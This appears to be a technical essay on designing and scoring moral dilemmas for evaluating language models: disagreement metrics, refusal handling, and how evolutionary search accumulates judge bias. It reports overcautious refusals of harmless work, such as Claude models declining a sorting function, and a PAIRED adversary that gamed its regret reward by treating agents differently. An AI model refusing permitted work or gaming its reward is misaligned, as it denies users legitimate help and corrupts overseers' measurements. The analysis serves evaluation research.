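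The most common human choice was an added option in 60.4% of the dilemmas where people wrote the added options and 62.2% of those where GPT-5 did. The average for the language models was 41.0% with human-written options and 82.0% with GPT-5's. People and GPT-5 wrote options for different dilemmas, so the difference may not be due to who wrote them.

This doesn't mean that 60% of the conflicts were false, because Choi and colleagues asked for options that would ease the conflict without settling it entirely for one side, and a compromise may serve each value only partly. The main prompt also favoured compromises by telling the models to consider whether an option helped resolve the conflict. In a follow-up with a neutral prompt, all twelve models chose the added options less often, and the share for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 66.1% to 53.4%.

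Even so, a forced choice between two actions can hide what people or models would prefer to do and change which values they appear to favour. When GPT-5 had four options instead of two, its choices in the film-based dilemmas moved 8.4 percentage points towards wisdom and 7.1 points away from freedom.

A tester can check whether two values really conflict by having one model propose the best action that serves both, and another judge whether the scenario allows it. The second step is important because a proposal may balance the values well but be impractical. In head-to-head comparisons, GPT-5's compromises won 64.7% of the time on balancing the two values but only 49.8% on feasibility, where Qwen 3.5 122B did best with 59.5%. The judging model should identify the sentence that permits or blocks the action, and assess how fully the action serves each value so that the tester doesn't reject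 a real conflict because of a weak compromise. One workable proposal is enough to show that a scenario fails, but a workable action may still exist even after several failed proposals have made that less likely.

### Turning the conditions into a grade

An evolutionary search has to rank scenarios, but yes-or-no conditions leave many of them tied. A crude scale based on the solver's results, with 0 for a faulty encoding, 1 for compatible duties and 2 for a conflict, would still give 101 of the 130 synthetic dilemmas the top score.

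The judge could score each condition from 0 to 1 to get a finer scale. Averaging these scores would be a mistake, because a scenario has to meet all four conditions. The invented scores below illustrate the problem.

| | Vague but real conflict | Balanced, with an easy way out |
|---|---|---|
| Both values apply | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Agent can serve each alone | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| No action serves both | 0.7 | 0.1 |
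| Neither plainly outweighs | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.725 | 0.775 |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Lowest score | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The average ranks the scenario with the easy way out higher, while the product and the lowest score both rank the real conflict higher. The lowest score is easier to interpret because it shows which condition needs work. But it doesn't change when the other conditions improve, whereas the product would rise.

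Grading also loses information. A score of 0.5 for "no action serves both" could reflect uncertainty about what the story allows, an action that serves each value only partly, or an action that would serve both but might not work. Each case needs a different rewrite, and the score doesn't show the generator which one to make.

A grade can also keep rising after a scenario has met a condition. Once the story establishes that nobody can reach the patient, repeating the fact doesn't make the conflict more real. But if the repetition makes the judge more confident, the grade might rise from 0.8 to 0.95, and the search would keep the longer text.

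It therefore makes sense to grade only how closely the two values are balanced and keep the other three conditions as yes-or-no tests. One way to grade the balance is to write the best argument for each side and have a judge compare them in both orders. If swapping the order reverses the judge's preference, the arguments may be close.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested their judges on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated for quality, and the results give some idea of how well this might work. The larger judge reversed its preference 16.6% of the time when people rated the two arguments about equally, compared with 2.6% when people strongly preferred one. For a smaller judge the figures were 35.1% and 22.7%, so its reversals were a much weaker sign that the arguments were close. Even the larger judge usually stuck with one argument when people saw little difference,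 so a steady preference doesn't show that a scenario is lopsided. The ratings also measured the quality of the arguments, not which option was better.

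## Scoring how much models disagree

A judge that reads only the text of a scenario can only estimate whether its two sides are balanced. A tester who can run several subject models can observe how they respond. If some of them warn the daughter in the clinic scenario and others keep her father's secret, then neither option is so much better that every model chooses it. The models may rank the two values differently, but they can also disagree for reasons unrelated to values.

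### From value pairs to a disagreement score

Zhang and colleagues designed their 2025 stress test to find faults in model specifications, the documents that set out how a company's models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's conversations with users. For each pair, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3 wrote a user question that would force a trade-off between the two values, then two more versions, one slanted heavily towards each value. The researchers removed refusals and incomplete outputs.

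They added the slant because the first versions were often too neutral to put a model under pressure. But a slanted question adds a user who has already decided, without bringing the two values closer to balance. Models may then disagree because some push back against users more readily than others, whatever the values involved.

Twelve models answered the questions: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Asking a judge for a numerical score often gave inconsistent results, so Claude 4 Opus first wrote a rubric for each question. For each of the two values, the rubric described seven ways of answering, from extreme opposition to the value (0) through neutrality (3) to extreme favour (6). A judge then matched each response to a position on each scale.

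If rᵢᵛ is the score of model i on value v, the disagreement on question x among a set of models M is

D(x, M) = max over v ∈ {v1, v2} of STD({rᵢᵛ : i ∈ M}).

D is the larger of the two standard deviations of the twelve models' scores, one for each value. The researchers kept questions with D of at least 1.5, which guarantees that some pair of models differs by three or more points on one of the values. After they removed near-duplicates, 43,960 questions remained.

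### Working the formula

These invented scores on a single value show what the threshold lets through.

| Scores of the twelve models | Standard deviation | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven at 6, one at 0 | 1.66 | Yes |
| Six at 2, six at 5 | 1.50 | Yes, just |
| Six at 2, six at 4 | 1.00 | No |

In the first row the mean is 5.5. Eleven models are 0.5 above it and one is 5.5 below, so the variance is (11 × 0.25 + 30.25)/12 = 2.75, and its square root is 1.66. In the second row the mean is 3.5 and every model is 1.5 away from it. (Dividing by 11 instead of 12, as some software does, raises every figure by about 4% and leaves the order unchanged.)

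So one outlier can outscore an even split. More generally, if a share q of the models sits Δ points away from all the rest, the standard deviation is

Δ√(q(1 − q)).

The square root is largest when the models split evenly, but a wide gap can make up for a lopsided split. With twelve models, a question with one dissenter passes the threshold only if the dissenter is the full six points away from the others. The question needs a gap of five points with two dissenters, four points with three to five, and three points with an even split. The third row of the table fails, even though half the models moderately oppose a value and half moderately favour it, which is probably close to what a tester wants.

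Outliers were common enough that Zhang and colleagues studied them separately. They counted a response as an outlier if it was at least four points away from the responses of nine or more other models. Grok 4 produced the most outliers, often by going along with requests that other models treated as harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second, often by refusing harmless requests. In one case, three Claude models wouldn't simply write a list-sorting function for a student with an assignment due the next day. We can learn something about those models from this, but hardly anyone would call the request a hard choice between values.

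A simple fix is to recompute D with each model left out in turn and keep the lowest result. D then drops to 0 for the eleven-to-one question, but only to 1.49 for the split between 2 and 5. It would be wise to leave out each company in turn as well, because models from the same company tended to express similar values, so five Claude models and five OpenAI models don't give ten independent results. A five-to-five split between them may reflect a real difference in priorities, but perhaps only one, between the two companies' training.

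Another weakness is that D is calculated for each value separately. The instructions for writing the rubric are to vary the emphasis on one value while holding the other fixed, so a response can score high on both. Suppose all twelve models keep the patient's secret and score 6 on confidentiality. Six also suggest that the daughter ask her father how he feels about flying, and score 5 on preventing harm. The other six just decline, and score 2. D is 1.5 and the scenario passes, although no model gives up confidentiality to prevent harm and half find a way to serve both values, at least in part. A tester can catch this by checking whether models with higher scores on one value have lower scores on the other.

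### What else widens the spread

Even when the two scores move in opposite directions, the cause may be chance rather than different priorities. D uses one score per model, and a model's response can vary between runs. If twelve copies of the same model were each equally likely to give a response that scores 1 or one that scores 5, the question would still pass about 96% of the time, because it fails only when ten or more copies get the same score.

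Several responses from each model would expose this, because the total variance then splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of the models' averages + average variance within a model.

For the twelve copies, the first part is 0 and the second part is 4. For six models that always score 1 and six that always score 5, the first part is 4 and the second part is 0. The total is 4 in both cases, but the models differ from each other only in the latter case. The result from the twelve copies still has some use, since a model that wavers may be facing a balanced choice, but a tester can find that out more easily by running one model many times.

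Repeated runs don't help with ambiguous wording. When the daughter asks whether her father is "fit to travel", one model may take it as a request for a medical verdict and another as a question about whether he has mentioned feeling ill. If each model reads it the same way every time, their answers will differ consistently for a reason unrelated to how they rank confidentiality. The tester has to spell out each reading and see whether the difference disappears. The spread also grows when some models refuse and others answer.

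The judge that scores the responses also makes mistakes, and random mistakes raise D on average. If the true standard deviation is 1.2 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the measured figure will be around 1.5, which is enough to pass. Taking the larger of two noisy figures raises D slightly more.

Some of the judge's errors may be systematic. The scoring prompt in the stress test shows all twelve responses together, each labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. If the judge associates Grok with bluntness or Claude with caution, the names could influence its scores and create the kind of difference the researchers were looking for. Removing the names and shuffling the responses would take almost no effort. In a summary of the work, Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they relied mainly on Claude models as judges and that the list of values leans towards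 those Claude expresses most.

There is some evidence that stable priorities explain part of the spread. In an Alignment Forum post, Tim treated each of the 43,960 questions as a contest between its two values. For each AI model, he fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns every value a strength and predicts that the stronger one will usually win, and he corrected for questions slanted towards one side. Rankings fitted on 90% of the contests predicted the winners of the rest with accuracies from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok 4, compared with 50% for guessing.

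A ranking of values therefore explains only a modest part of the behavior of o4-mini, o3 (62.6%) and GPT-4o (63.9%). The two best-predicted models, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (85.6%), also produced the most outliers. I suspect the two results are related, because a model that complies with almost everything, or refuses often, would consistently favor the same kinds of values even without a detailed ranking of them, but the data don't settle this.

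### Disagreement and faults in a specification

Zhang and colleagues designed the stress test to establish a link between disagreement among models and problems in the specification itself. They took 1,000 random questions from the whole pool and 1,000 on which OpenAI's five models disagreed strongly. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) checked each response against OpenAI's published specification. A response failed if the majority found it non-compliant or couldn't tell.

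| Result for OpenAI's five models | Random questions | High disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some pass, some fail | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The share of questions on which all five failed rose from 0.7% in the lowest range of disagreement to 9.7% in the highest.

The last row matters most to the paper's argument, because if five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. The paper's example is a request for risky information that might serve legitimate research. Helping breaks a safety rule, and refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions.

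The middle row matters just as much when choosing a fitness score. On 77% of the high-disagreement questions, the judges accepted at least one model's answer but not all of them. In many of these cases, a model may simply have got it wrong. The questions in the top row aren't all clean value conflicts either. On one question about making weapons for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to build a gun, and they differed only in whether they suggested something safer.

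The percentages also depend on which model is judging. Agreement among the three judges, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of responses and o3 flagged 35.5%. If one judge's objection is enough to fail a response, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. The finding that the percentages rise with disagreement is better supported than any single figure, but it doesn't show that the specification caused the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues note that differences in pretraining and alignment methods could contribute.

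### When every model agrees

A low score doesn't show that a scenario lacks a conflict. Companies train their models on similar data and towards similar goals, so the models may all resolve a real conflict in the same way. If all twelve had learned to put medical secrecy above almost everything else, they would all refuse to warn the daughter, and D would be 0 even though her father was still in danger. Adding one model with different training could raise D without any change to the scenario.

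In the stress test, for example, OpenAI's models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Their specification calls for factual accuracy, but it also says that no topic is off limits and that models should present views from across the spectrum. These principles conflict, yet a search for disagreement would discard the question because the models all responded the same way. Like item information, the score depends on both the scenario and the models.

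Discarding such cases also distorts any comparison based on the rest. On the high-disagreement questions, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth. The directions of these differences may well be right, but their sizes will look larger than they would across the whole pool because the researchers selected questions on which the models differed. A tester who wants to know what every current model prioritizes would need the questions that the filter removed.

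### Comparing probabilities instead of scores

Researchers can also measure disagreement directly from the models' choices, without a rubric. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) needed controversial dilemmas for *Me, Myself, and π*, which tests whether models can predict their own decisions. They combined six moral conflicts, five relationships, five settings and five complications, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write one two-option dilemma for each of the 750 combinations. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi-K2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) then answered each dilemma five times with the probability of choosing each option, and the researchers averaged each judge's answers.

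If P, Q and R are the three averaged distributions and M is their mean, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q, R) = ⅓[KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M) + KL(R‖M)],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the three judges give the same probabilities and grows as they move apart. The researchers kept dilemmas that scored above 0.2, which left 196 of the 750.

The invented probabilities below show how the filter behaves. The divergence uses natural logarithms, but base-2 logarithms would give larger numbers and the same decisions.

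| Each judge's probability of warning the daughter | JSD | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | No |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.13 | No |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | Yes |

The filter discards the dilemma in the first row, where each judge is evenly split between the options, even though a count of one model's choices would rate it highest. The last row scores highest because two judges confidently agree and the third confidently disagrees with them. With only three judges, one unusual model is enough to produce that pattern.

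Averaging five answers removes much of the sampling noise left in D, and using probabilities avoids the errors a judge makes when interpreting free text. But the judges only state what they would probably do. The complications also include a 50% chance of failure and facts that other people in the story don't know, so two judges with the same priorities could still disagree about how much risk to accept.

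### Adding strength of preference

Disagreement between models means more when the models on each side clearly prefer their own option. To choose a model for generating scenarios with ConflictScope, Liu and colleagues compared candidates on how often subject models agreed on a scenario and how strongly they preferred one action to the other. On 320 unfiltered scenarios per comparison, Qwen-3.6-27B produced less agreement than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the generators in the original ConflictScope work, while the strength of preference was about the same.

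The second measure protects against an easy way of lowering agreement, which is to write scenarios so vague or trivial that models pick almost at random. The combinations suggest different explanations:

| | Strong preferences | Weak preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | Different priorities, or different readings of the text | Close balance, vagueness or noise |
| Models agree | One option prevails, or the models share a priority | A slight shared leaning |

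Even when models have strong preferences, they may disagree only because each confidently reads an ambiguous phrase differently. Selecting for strong preferences can also miss the closest choices, since a model that finds two options evenly matched should have a weak preference. The two measures together are better for finding scenarios that models disagree on than scenarios that each model finds hard.

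Liu and colleagues used two measures, disagreement and strength, to pick a generator, and a separate quality filter to pick scenarios. They asked for 20 scenarios for each of 2,029 pairs of values, or 40,580 in all. Although the generator had done well on both measures, the filter removed about 72% of its scenarios, leaving 11,188. The same Qwen model wrote the scenarios, filtered them and judged the responses, so all three steps may share blind spots.

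### Rewarding a generator for disagreement

All of these methods measure disagreement after the writing is done. *AdAEM* builds it into the search. The algorithm starts from a small set of general social topics, collects answers from models developed in different cultures and periods, and rewrites the most promising questions to draw the answers further apart. For a question x and K models, it looks for the x that maximises

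JSD[p₁(v|x), …, p_K(v|x)] + (β/K) Σᵢ JS[p̂(v|x), pᵢ(v|x)],

where pᵢ(v|x) is the distribution of values in model i's answers, p̂(v|x) is the distribution of values in the question itself, and β sets the weight of the second term. The first term rewards differences between models. The second rewards answers whose values differ from the question's, so that a model doesn't get credit for echoing what it was asked. Zhang and colleagues' slanted questions have no such safeguard.

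The search produced 12,310 questions, which the researchers used to compare 16 models. One question was whether limits on campaign finance can reduce the influence of private wealth on politics. Such questions may separate models well, but they aren't dilemmas in the sense used here. One answer might stress equality and another freedom without either involving a tradeoff, and the objective doesn't require the two values to conflict.

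*AdAEM* also deliberately uses differences in what models know, by favouring recent events that most of them haven't memorised. This helps keep questions fresh, but it can confuse differences in knowledge with differences in values. Suppose the clinic patient takes a drug that regulators recently linked to blood clots on flights. A model trained on reports of the link warns the daughter, while an older one doesn't identify the danger and keeps the secret. Their responses differ widely, even though both models might rank confidentiality and safety in the same order.

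A well-known case from reinforcement learning shows how far a generator can go in this direction. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, in which one learner, the adversary, designs tasks for two others, the protagonist and the antagonist. The adversary's reward is

regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist),

where U is the score an agent earns on the task. The antagonist also tries to raise this number, and the protagonist tries to lower it. An adversary paid only for the protagonist's failures could set impossible tasks. With regret, an impossible task earns nothing because both agents fail, so the adversary should look for the easiest task that the antagonist can do and the protagonist can't.

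That reasoning assumes that both agents face the same task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers tried PAIRED on a simulated robot and let the adversary change a joint's resistance while the agent was moving. The adversary appeared to tell the two agents apart. It made movement harder for the protagonist and easier for the antagonist, which widened the gap in their scores without producing a useful task. The researchers never fully worked out how it did this. It may have recognised the agents by the positions they tended to reach, and the antagonist may have learned to return to positions that identified it.

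The same move is easiest to imagine in a dilemma that unfolds over several messages, with the generator playing the daughter. If one model hesitates in its first reply, the generator, as the daughter, can say that her father has collapsed before. If another model seems firm, the generator can drop the subject. The first model then gives the warning, the second keeps the secret, and the score records a large disagreement even though the two models in effect faced different scenarios. Fixing the daughter's messages in advance would prevent this.

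A fixed text, the same for every model, limits the generator more, but it can still contain cues that affect one model more than another. It might mention a policy that resembles one company's specification, or say that "assistants made by Anthropic never discuss patients", which affects Claude in particular. The subject models in such a search don't learn, so they can't collude as the antagonist may have done, but the generator can find these cues without collusion.

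Testers can look for such cues by removing company names and policies from a scenario and measuring the disagreement again. They can also keep some models out of the search, including at least one from each company, and run them only on the finished scenarios. If the models used in the search disagree on a scenario but the held-out models from the same companies don't, the disagreement probably comes from quirks of the first group.

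## Handling refusals without losing the hard cases

Subject models sometimes refuse to answer. In the clinic scenario, a model might reply only that it can't help with that request, so the tester pays for a call that produces no choice to count. Giving lower scores to scenarios that draw refusals would reduce this waste, but it would also penalize many of the serious conflicts between values, because they involve the dangerous and sensitive topics on which models refuse most.

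### Three events that leave no choice to count

- Generator refusal: the generator declines to write or rewrite a scenario, so there is nothing to test.
- Subject refusal: the scenario exists, but the subject model declines to engage with it.
- Non-committal answer: the subject model discusses the scenario, perhaps at length, without choosing.

A generator refusal wastes a call, so a designer might favour topics the generator never refuses. The search will drift toward those topics anyway, because a scenario that the generator won't rewrite has no offspring. A subject refusal leaves a gap in the data and can also inflate the disagreement score, since one outlying model may be enough to pass the threshold. Penalising scenarios that draw refusals can therefore seem to protect against false disagreement. Non-committal answers favour neither value, so a designer might prefer scenarios that get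 clear answers, but many of those will strongly favour one value.

Many apparent refusals are formatting failures. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models a set of two-option scenarios about cultural values. Of 148,500 responses in English, 2,658 (1.79%) contained no usable choice, but only 51 of these were explicit refusals. Most of the rest were blank or could not be parsed. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports the same impression from moral dilemmas, and adds that subtle changes to the prompt had a fairly large effect on the response rate. Penalizing missing answers would therefore partly select for scenarios that produce answers the parser can read.

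Judges sometimes refuse too. Wu and colleagues asked three models to label the value behind each of 33,020 actions and excluded refusals from each model's count. GPT-4o-mini's count was 121 below the total when it chose among six moral foundations, and 744 below when it chose among Schwartz's ten values. The actions were the same both times, so the difference must have come from the question.

### Scenarios the generator won't write

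The stress test by Zhang and colleagues shows that dropping generator refusals can heavily deplete a few topics even when the overall loss is small. Three questions for each value pair would have made 450,000, but just over 410,000 remained after filtering, a loss of less than 9%. The researchers acknowledge that genuine biological and chemical risk scenarios are underrepresented because safety measures blocked many of the requests to write them.

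This also changes which scenarios remain. A biological scenario that gets through is more likely to be a harmless request that sounds dangerous, and the researchers found many refusals of such requests. In one, a user wanted a study roadmap for synthetic biology, and a safety filter on Claude 4 Opus blocked the answer. A ranking built on cases like this would be a poor measure of how a model weighs public safety against the freedom to learn.

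When the generator refuses to write a scenario, no later step can recover it. The tester can log the value pair and topic of each refused request, publish the refusal rate for each topic, and limit any conclusions to the topics the scenario set covers.

### Missing data or a choice

When the clinic assistant refuses to help the daughter, it has arguably chosen confidentiality. One of the scenario's two actions was to decline to discuss her father's health, and a refusal does that. The consequence is also the same, since she gets no warning and he boards the plane.

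But the model may have refused without weighing the two values. Perhaps the word "diagnosis" triggered a general rule against giving medical advice, and the model would have refused even if the patient himself had asked, in which case its refusal counts as missing data.

Some refusals look like choices. In the stress test, three Claude models declined to write a letter in the voice of a user's dead father. The stated reason was that the letter might blur important boundaries during the user's grief, which puts the user's wellbeing, as the model sees it, above the request. A developer might also want a model to refuse. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists declining to respond to moral dilemmas as one of three positions on how models should behave. If a model followed that position, discarding its refusals would remove its most consistent behaviour.

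Other refusals depend more on the topic or the model than on the value conflict. On high-disagreement questions, Zhang and colleagues found that o3 refused sensitive requests outright more often than any other model. Claude models usually declined more softly, with some explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than 10% of requests. All the models refused more on sensitive topics, including child grooming. OpenAI's models gave more outright refusals on chemical risks, and Claude 4 Opus gave more on biological risks.

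The researchers attribute the Opus pattern to constitutional classifiers, filters that run alongside the model. If a filter blocks a reply, the refusal isn't evidence of the model's own priorities. Some refusals are mistakes. Several larger models declined to write code using "unsafe" types in Rust, a programming language in which "unsafe" is a standard term, while smaller versions correctly treated the request as harmless.

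A control scenario can help separate the two readings. It keeps the topic and vocabulary but removes the conflict, for example by saying the patient has agreed to let staff tell his daughter everything. A model that still refuses is probably reacting to the topic. If it refuses only when the patient has asked for secrecy, it is probably protecting his secret.

### What the two readings do to a win rate

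Suppose 100 scenarios set confidentiality against preventing harm. A model refuses 40 of them, keeps the secret in 45 and gives the warning in 15. If the tester discards the refusals, confidentiality wins 45 of 60, or 75%. If refusals count as choices for confidentiality, it wins 85 of 100, or 85%. If the model actually preferred preventing harm in all 40 scenarios it refused, confidentiality wins only 45%.

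The gap between the highest and lowest figures is 40 percentage points, the same as the share of scenarios refused. With 1.79% of answers missing, as in the study by Didenko and colleagues, the gap would be less than two points, so how the missing answers are handled would hardly affect the average. Even in that study, the missing answers were clustered, with four of the twenty models giving no usable answer to between 5 and 11 of the scenarios, however many times the researchers ran them.

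Discarding refusals treats the 40 refused scenarios as if they would have split three to one, like the other 60. That would be reasonable if refusals were random. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) gave models personas to answer as, and Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once for 107 of 627 personas. It refused more often for personas who were aged 15 to 18, very religious or without a high-school education. The paper warns that refusals can suppress answers for the profiles a test is meant to probe.

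*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) found something similar with questions from a European social survey. People most often declined to say where they stood on the left–right scale (14.9%) and whether they thought women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work (13.2%). At least one language model refused each of these questions completely, so the main analysis excluded the two questions that people themselves found most sensitive.

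### Answers that don't choose

The way a tester sets up the prompt affects how often models avoid choosing. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models withheld a verdict in 21.0% of cases when given only the story, with no instruction to judge it. The figure was 0.2% when the prompt included instructions to give an explanation and then a verdict, and 2.0% when the instructions were in the system prompt.

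The structured prompts also changed the verdicts. Models blamed the narrator in 38.2% of cases when the prompt asked for a verdict first, but in only 9.2% when they answered freely. Even if every withheld verdict had gone against the narrator, the rate for free answers would have been only about 30%.

Models usually commit to a decision when the tester asks for one, even without a list of labelled answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models to say in their own words what they would do in well-known dilemmas. Two judge models agreed that 97.5% of the 23,035 responses committed to a course of action. Models may therefore often hedge in free answers because nobody asked them to decide, although they may answer famous dilemmas more confidently than new ones.

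Evidence on offering a neutral option is mixed. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When the models compared values in the abstract, they gave neutral answers 48.2% to 100% of the time. On Chiu and colleagues' dilemmas, the Llama models still mostly chose an action, while versions of a small Mistral model were neutral in nearly every case.

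Mahajan and colleagues also show that the effect of discarding neutral answers depends on where they are discarded. Removing them from the abstract comparisons raised the correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's stated ranking and its forced choices from about 0.2 to about 0.7, apparently by filtering out weak preferences. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers and the researchers discarded those too, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models, because too few choices remained to rank the values reliably.

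In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney and let them choose a coin flip instead. The models hardly used that option, while people chose it far more often. Rewording it, for example as "I need more information", made little difference for most models. The contrast with the Mistral results may partly be because a coin flip still decides who gets the kidney, while "Depends" leaves the choice unmade.

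Models fine-tuned on human decisions did start flipping coins, but more than 60% of their indecisive answers were on cases where the human had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the human was undecided. A neutral answer is therefore weak evidence that a scenario is balanced.

A non-committal answer can still be a good one. The scoring guide in *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025) says that a response to a conflict between two core moral principles should reflect the ambiguity of the situation. A search that penalised non-committal answers would mark down a model for doing this.

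### Four treatments compared

The example of the 100 scenarios shows how the main treatments differ.

| Treatment | What happens to the 40 refusals | Result for confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | They drop out of the count | 75% of the remaining 60 |
| Penalise | The search breeds fewer scenarios like them | 75% at first, then a figure for a milder set |
| Record as a third outcome | They get their own category | 45% secret kept, 15% warning, 40% refused |
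| Require a choice | Each refusal becomes a forced answer, if the model complies | Somewhere from 45% to 85% |

Discarding unusable responses works for formatting failures, but it is safe for refusals only when they are rare. A tester can check whether discarding them affects the results by filling in the missing answers in different ways. Didenko and colleagues ran a second analysis that replaced each missing answer with the most common answer to that scenario. A stricter check is to count every refusal as a choice for one value, then for the other, and see whether the ranking of values changes.

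Penalising refusals is the most damaging treatment because it changes which scenarios the search produces. Suppose a scenario's fitness is S − λr, where S is its score before the penalty, r is the share of runs that end in refusal, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The collapsed-lung version might have S = 0.9 and r = 0.4, while a milder version about a prepaid ticket has S = 0.6 and r = 0. With λ = 1, the milder version wins by 0.6 to 0.5. It wins whenever λ is above 0.75, and the next generation is then built from it.

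Some refusals are mistakes and waste calls, which is the case for penalising them. But r is the same whether a model misread a harmless word or deliberately protected a secret. A penalty on non-committal answers might distort the set in another way. In Choi and colleagues' film-based dilemmas, models often chose the added compromise option, except where safety and security were at stake. If models hedge in the same pattern when they answer freely, the penalty would favour safety dilemmas over the rest.

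Recording a third outcome keeps the most information if refusals and non-committal answers have separate labels. Huang recorded them separately and treated the 1–2% of answers without a clear commitment as a result in their own right. It can be hard to tell whether a model has committed to an answer. The two judges agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both had scored, and all 159 disagreements were about this question, so human checks should concentrate on it. A ranking built from wins and losses has no obvious place for a third outcome, however, so the tester has to report it alongside the ranking.

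Requiring models to choose leaves fewer missing answers, but it measures something slightly different from how they respond when free to decline. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to analyse five dilemmas and pressed for a clear choice when several at first declined to endorse an action. The paper notes that the distinction between a model's initial response and a 'pressed' choice matters, so a tester should keep both.

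Forced answers are also least reliable when a model is close to undecided, which is where the tester needs them most, because a search for balanced scenarios will collect these cases. Huang asked models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it, so a consistent model should reverse its answer. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, mostly because it favoured the word "no". Such biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided and nearly vanished where it had a firm view.

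The better default is therefore to record refusal as a third outcome and to measure forced choices separately, varying the wording and order of the options. If a model still declines when the instructions require a choice, the tester should record only a refusal.

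## Why repeated selection favours the judge's errors

All four scores contain errors, and in an evolutionary search the generator can copy and strengthen whatever earned a bad scenario its undeserved points.

### Real conflict, bias and noise

The judge's score for a scenario can be written as

s = q + b + e.

Here q is real conflict, b is bias, the points the judge gives for features of the text that add no conflict, and e is noise that changes each time the judge reads the text. In the clinic scenario, the collapsed lung raises q, and the line about an assistant that "agonises over an impossible choice" raises b. If the judge gives the same text 7 on one reading and 8 on the next, the difference comes from e.

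A rewrite starts from the survivor's text, so it tends to keep both the lung and the agonising. It can't keep e, because the judge reads the new version afresh. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, similarly divides a trait in living things into a part that parents transmit and a part that they don't.

Price's equation describes how the average of any trait z changes over one generation:

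change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Fitness w is a parent's number of offspring divided by the average number, and Δz is the difference between a parent and its offspring. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) calls the first term selection and the second transmission. The equation follows from definitions alone, so it also applies outside biology.

Suppose a search keeps the top 10% of scenarios and rewrites each survivor equally often. Then w is 10 for each survivor and 0 for the rest, and Cov(w, q) is the survivors' average q minus the population average. If rewriting leaves q unchanged on average, the transmission term is zero and this difference is the whole gain in average q.

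To put a number on it, assume that q, b and e are independent and normally distributed.

1. The survivors' average score exceeds the population's by i·sd(s), where i is the selection intensity. *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* gives i as the height of the normal curve at the cut-off divided by the share kept. For the top 10%, that is 0.1755/0.1 = 1.755.
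2. Each extra point of score brings var(q)/var(s) points of real conflict on average, which is the slope of the regression of q on s.
3. Multiplying the two gives

gain in q = i·var(q)/sd(s).

The same steps give a gain in b of i·var(b)/sd(s). Plant breeders use an equivalent formula for a similar problem. They want to improve a plant's net genetic merit, which they can't observe, so they select on an index of things they can measure (Cerón-Rojas and Crossa, 2022, *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*).

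If all three variances are 1, sd(s) is √3, or 1.73, and q and b each gain 1.01 per round. The survivors score 3.04 above average, but their rewrites score only 2.03 above it, because a third of the survivors' advantage came from noise, which the rewrites don't inherit.

### When real improvements run out

Once a scenario meets all the conditions for a real conflict, most further changes either leave the conflict unchanged or spoil it. But the generator can always add another sentence about how hard the choice is. The variance of q among new variants is therefore likely to shrink while the variance of b stays about the same. The table keeps var(b) and var(e) at 1.

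| var(q) | Gain in real conflict | Gain in bias | Rise in average score | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.03 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.11 | 1.66 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 20% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0% |

In the last row, the scenarios' real quality does not improve, but the score still rises at about 60% of its original pace. A tester who watches only the score would notice the slowdown and probably attribute it to diminishing returns.

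The split between gains in real conflict and gains in bias depends only on how much q and b vary among the scenarios, so gentler selection doesn't change it. If the search keeps the top half instead of the top tenth, i falls to 0.80 and both gains shrink to 0.46. Averaging ten readings by the same judge doesn't change the split either. With the top tenth kept, averaging cuts var(e) to 0.1 and raises both gains to 1.21, so the search accumulates bias faster along with real conflict.

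The constant error described earlier does no harm for the same reason: its var(b) is zero.

### What breaks the assumptions

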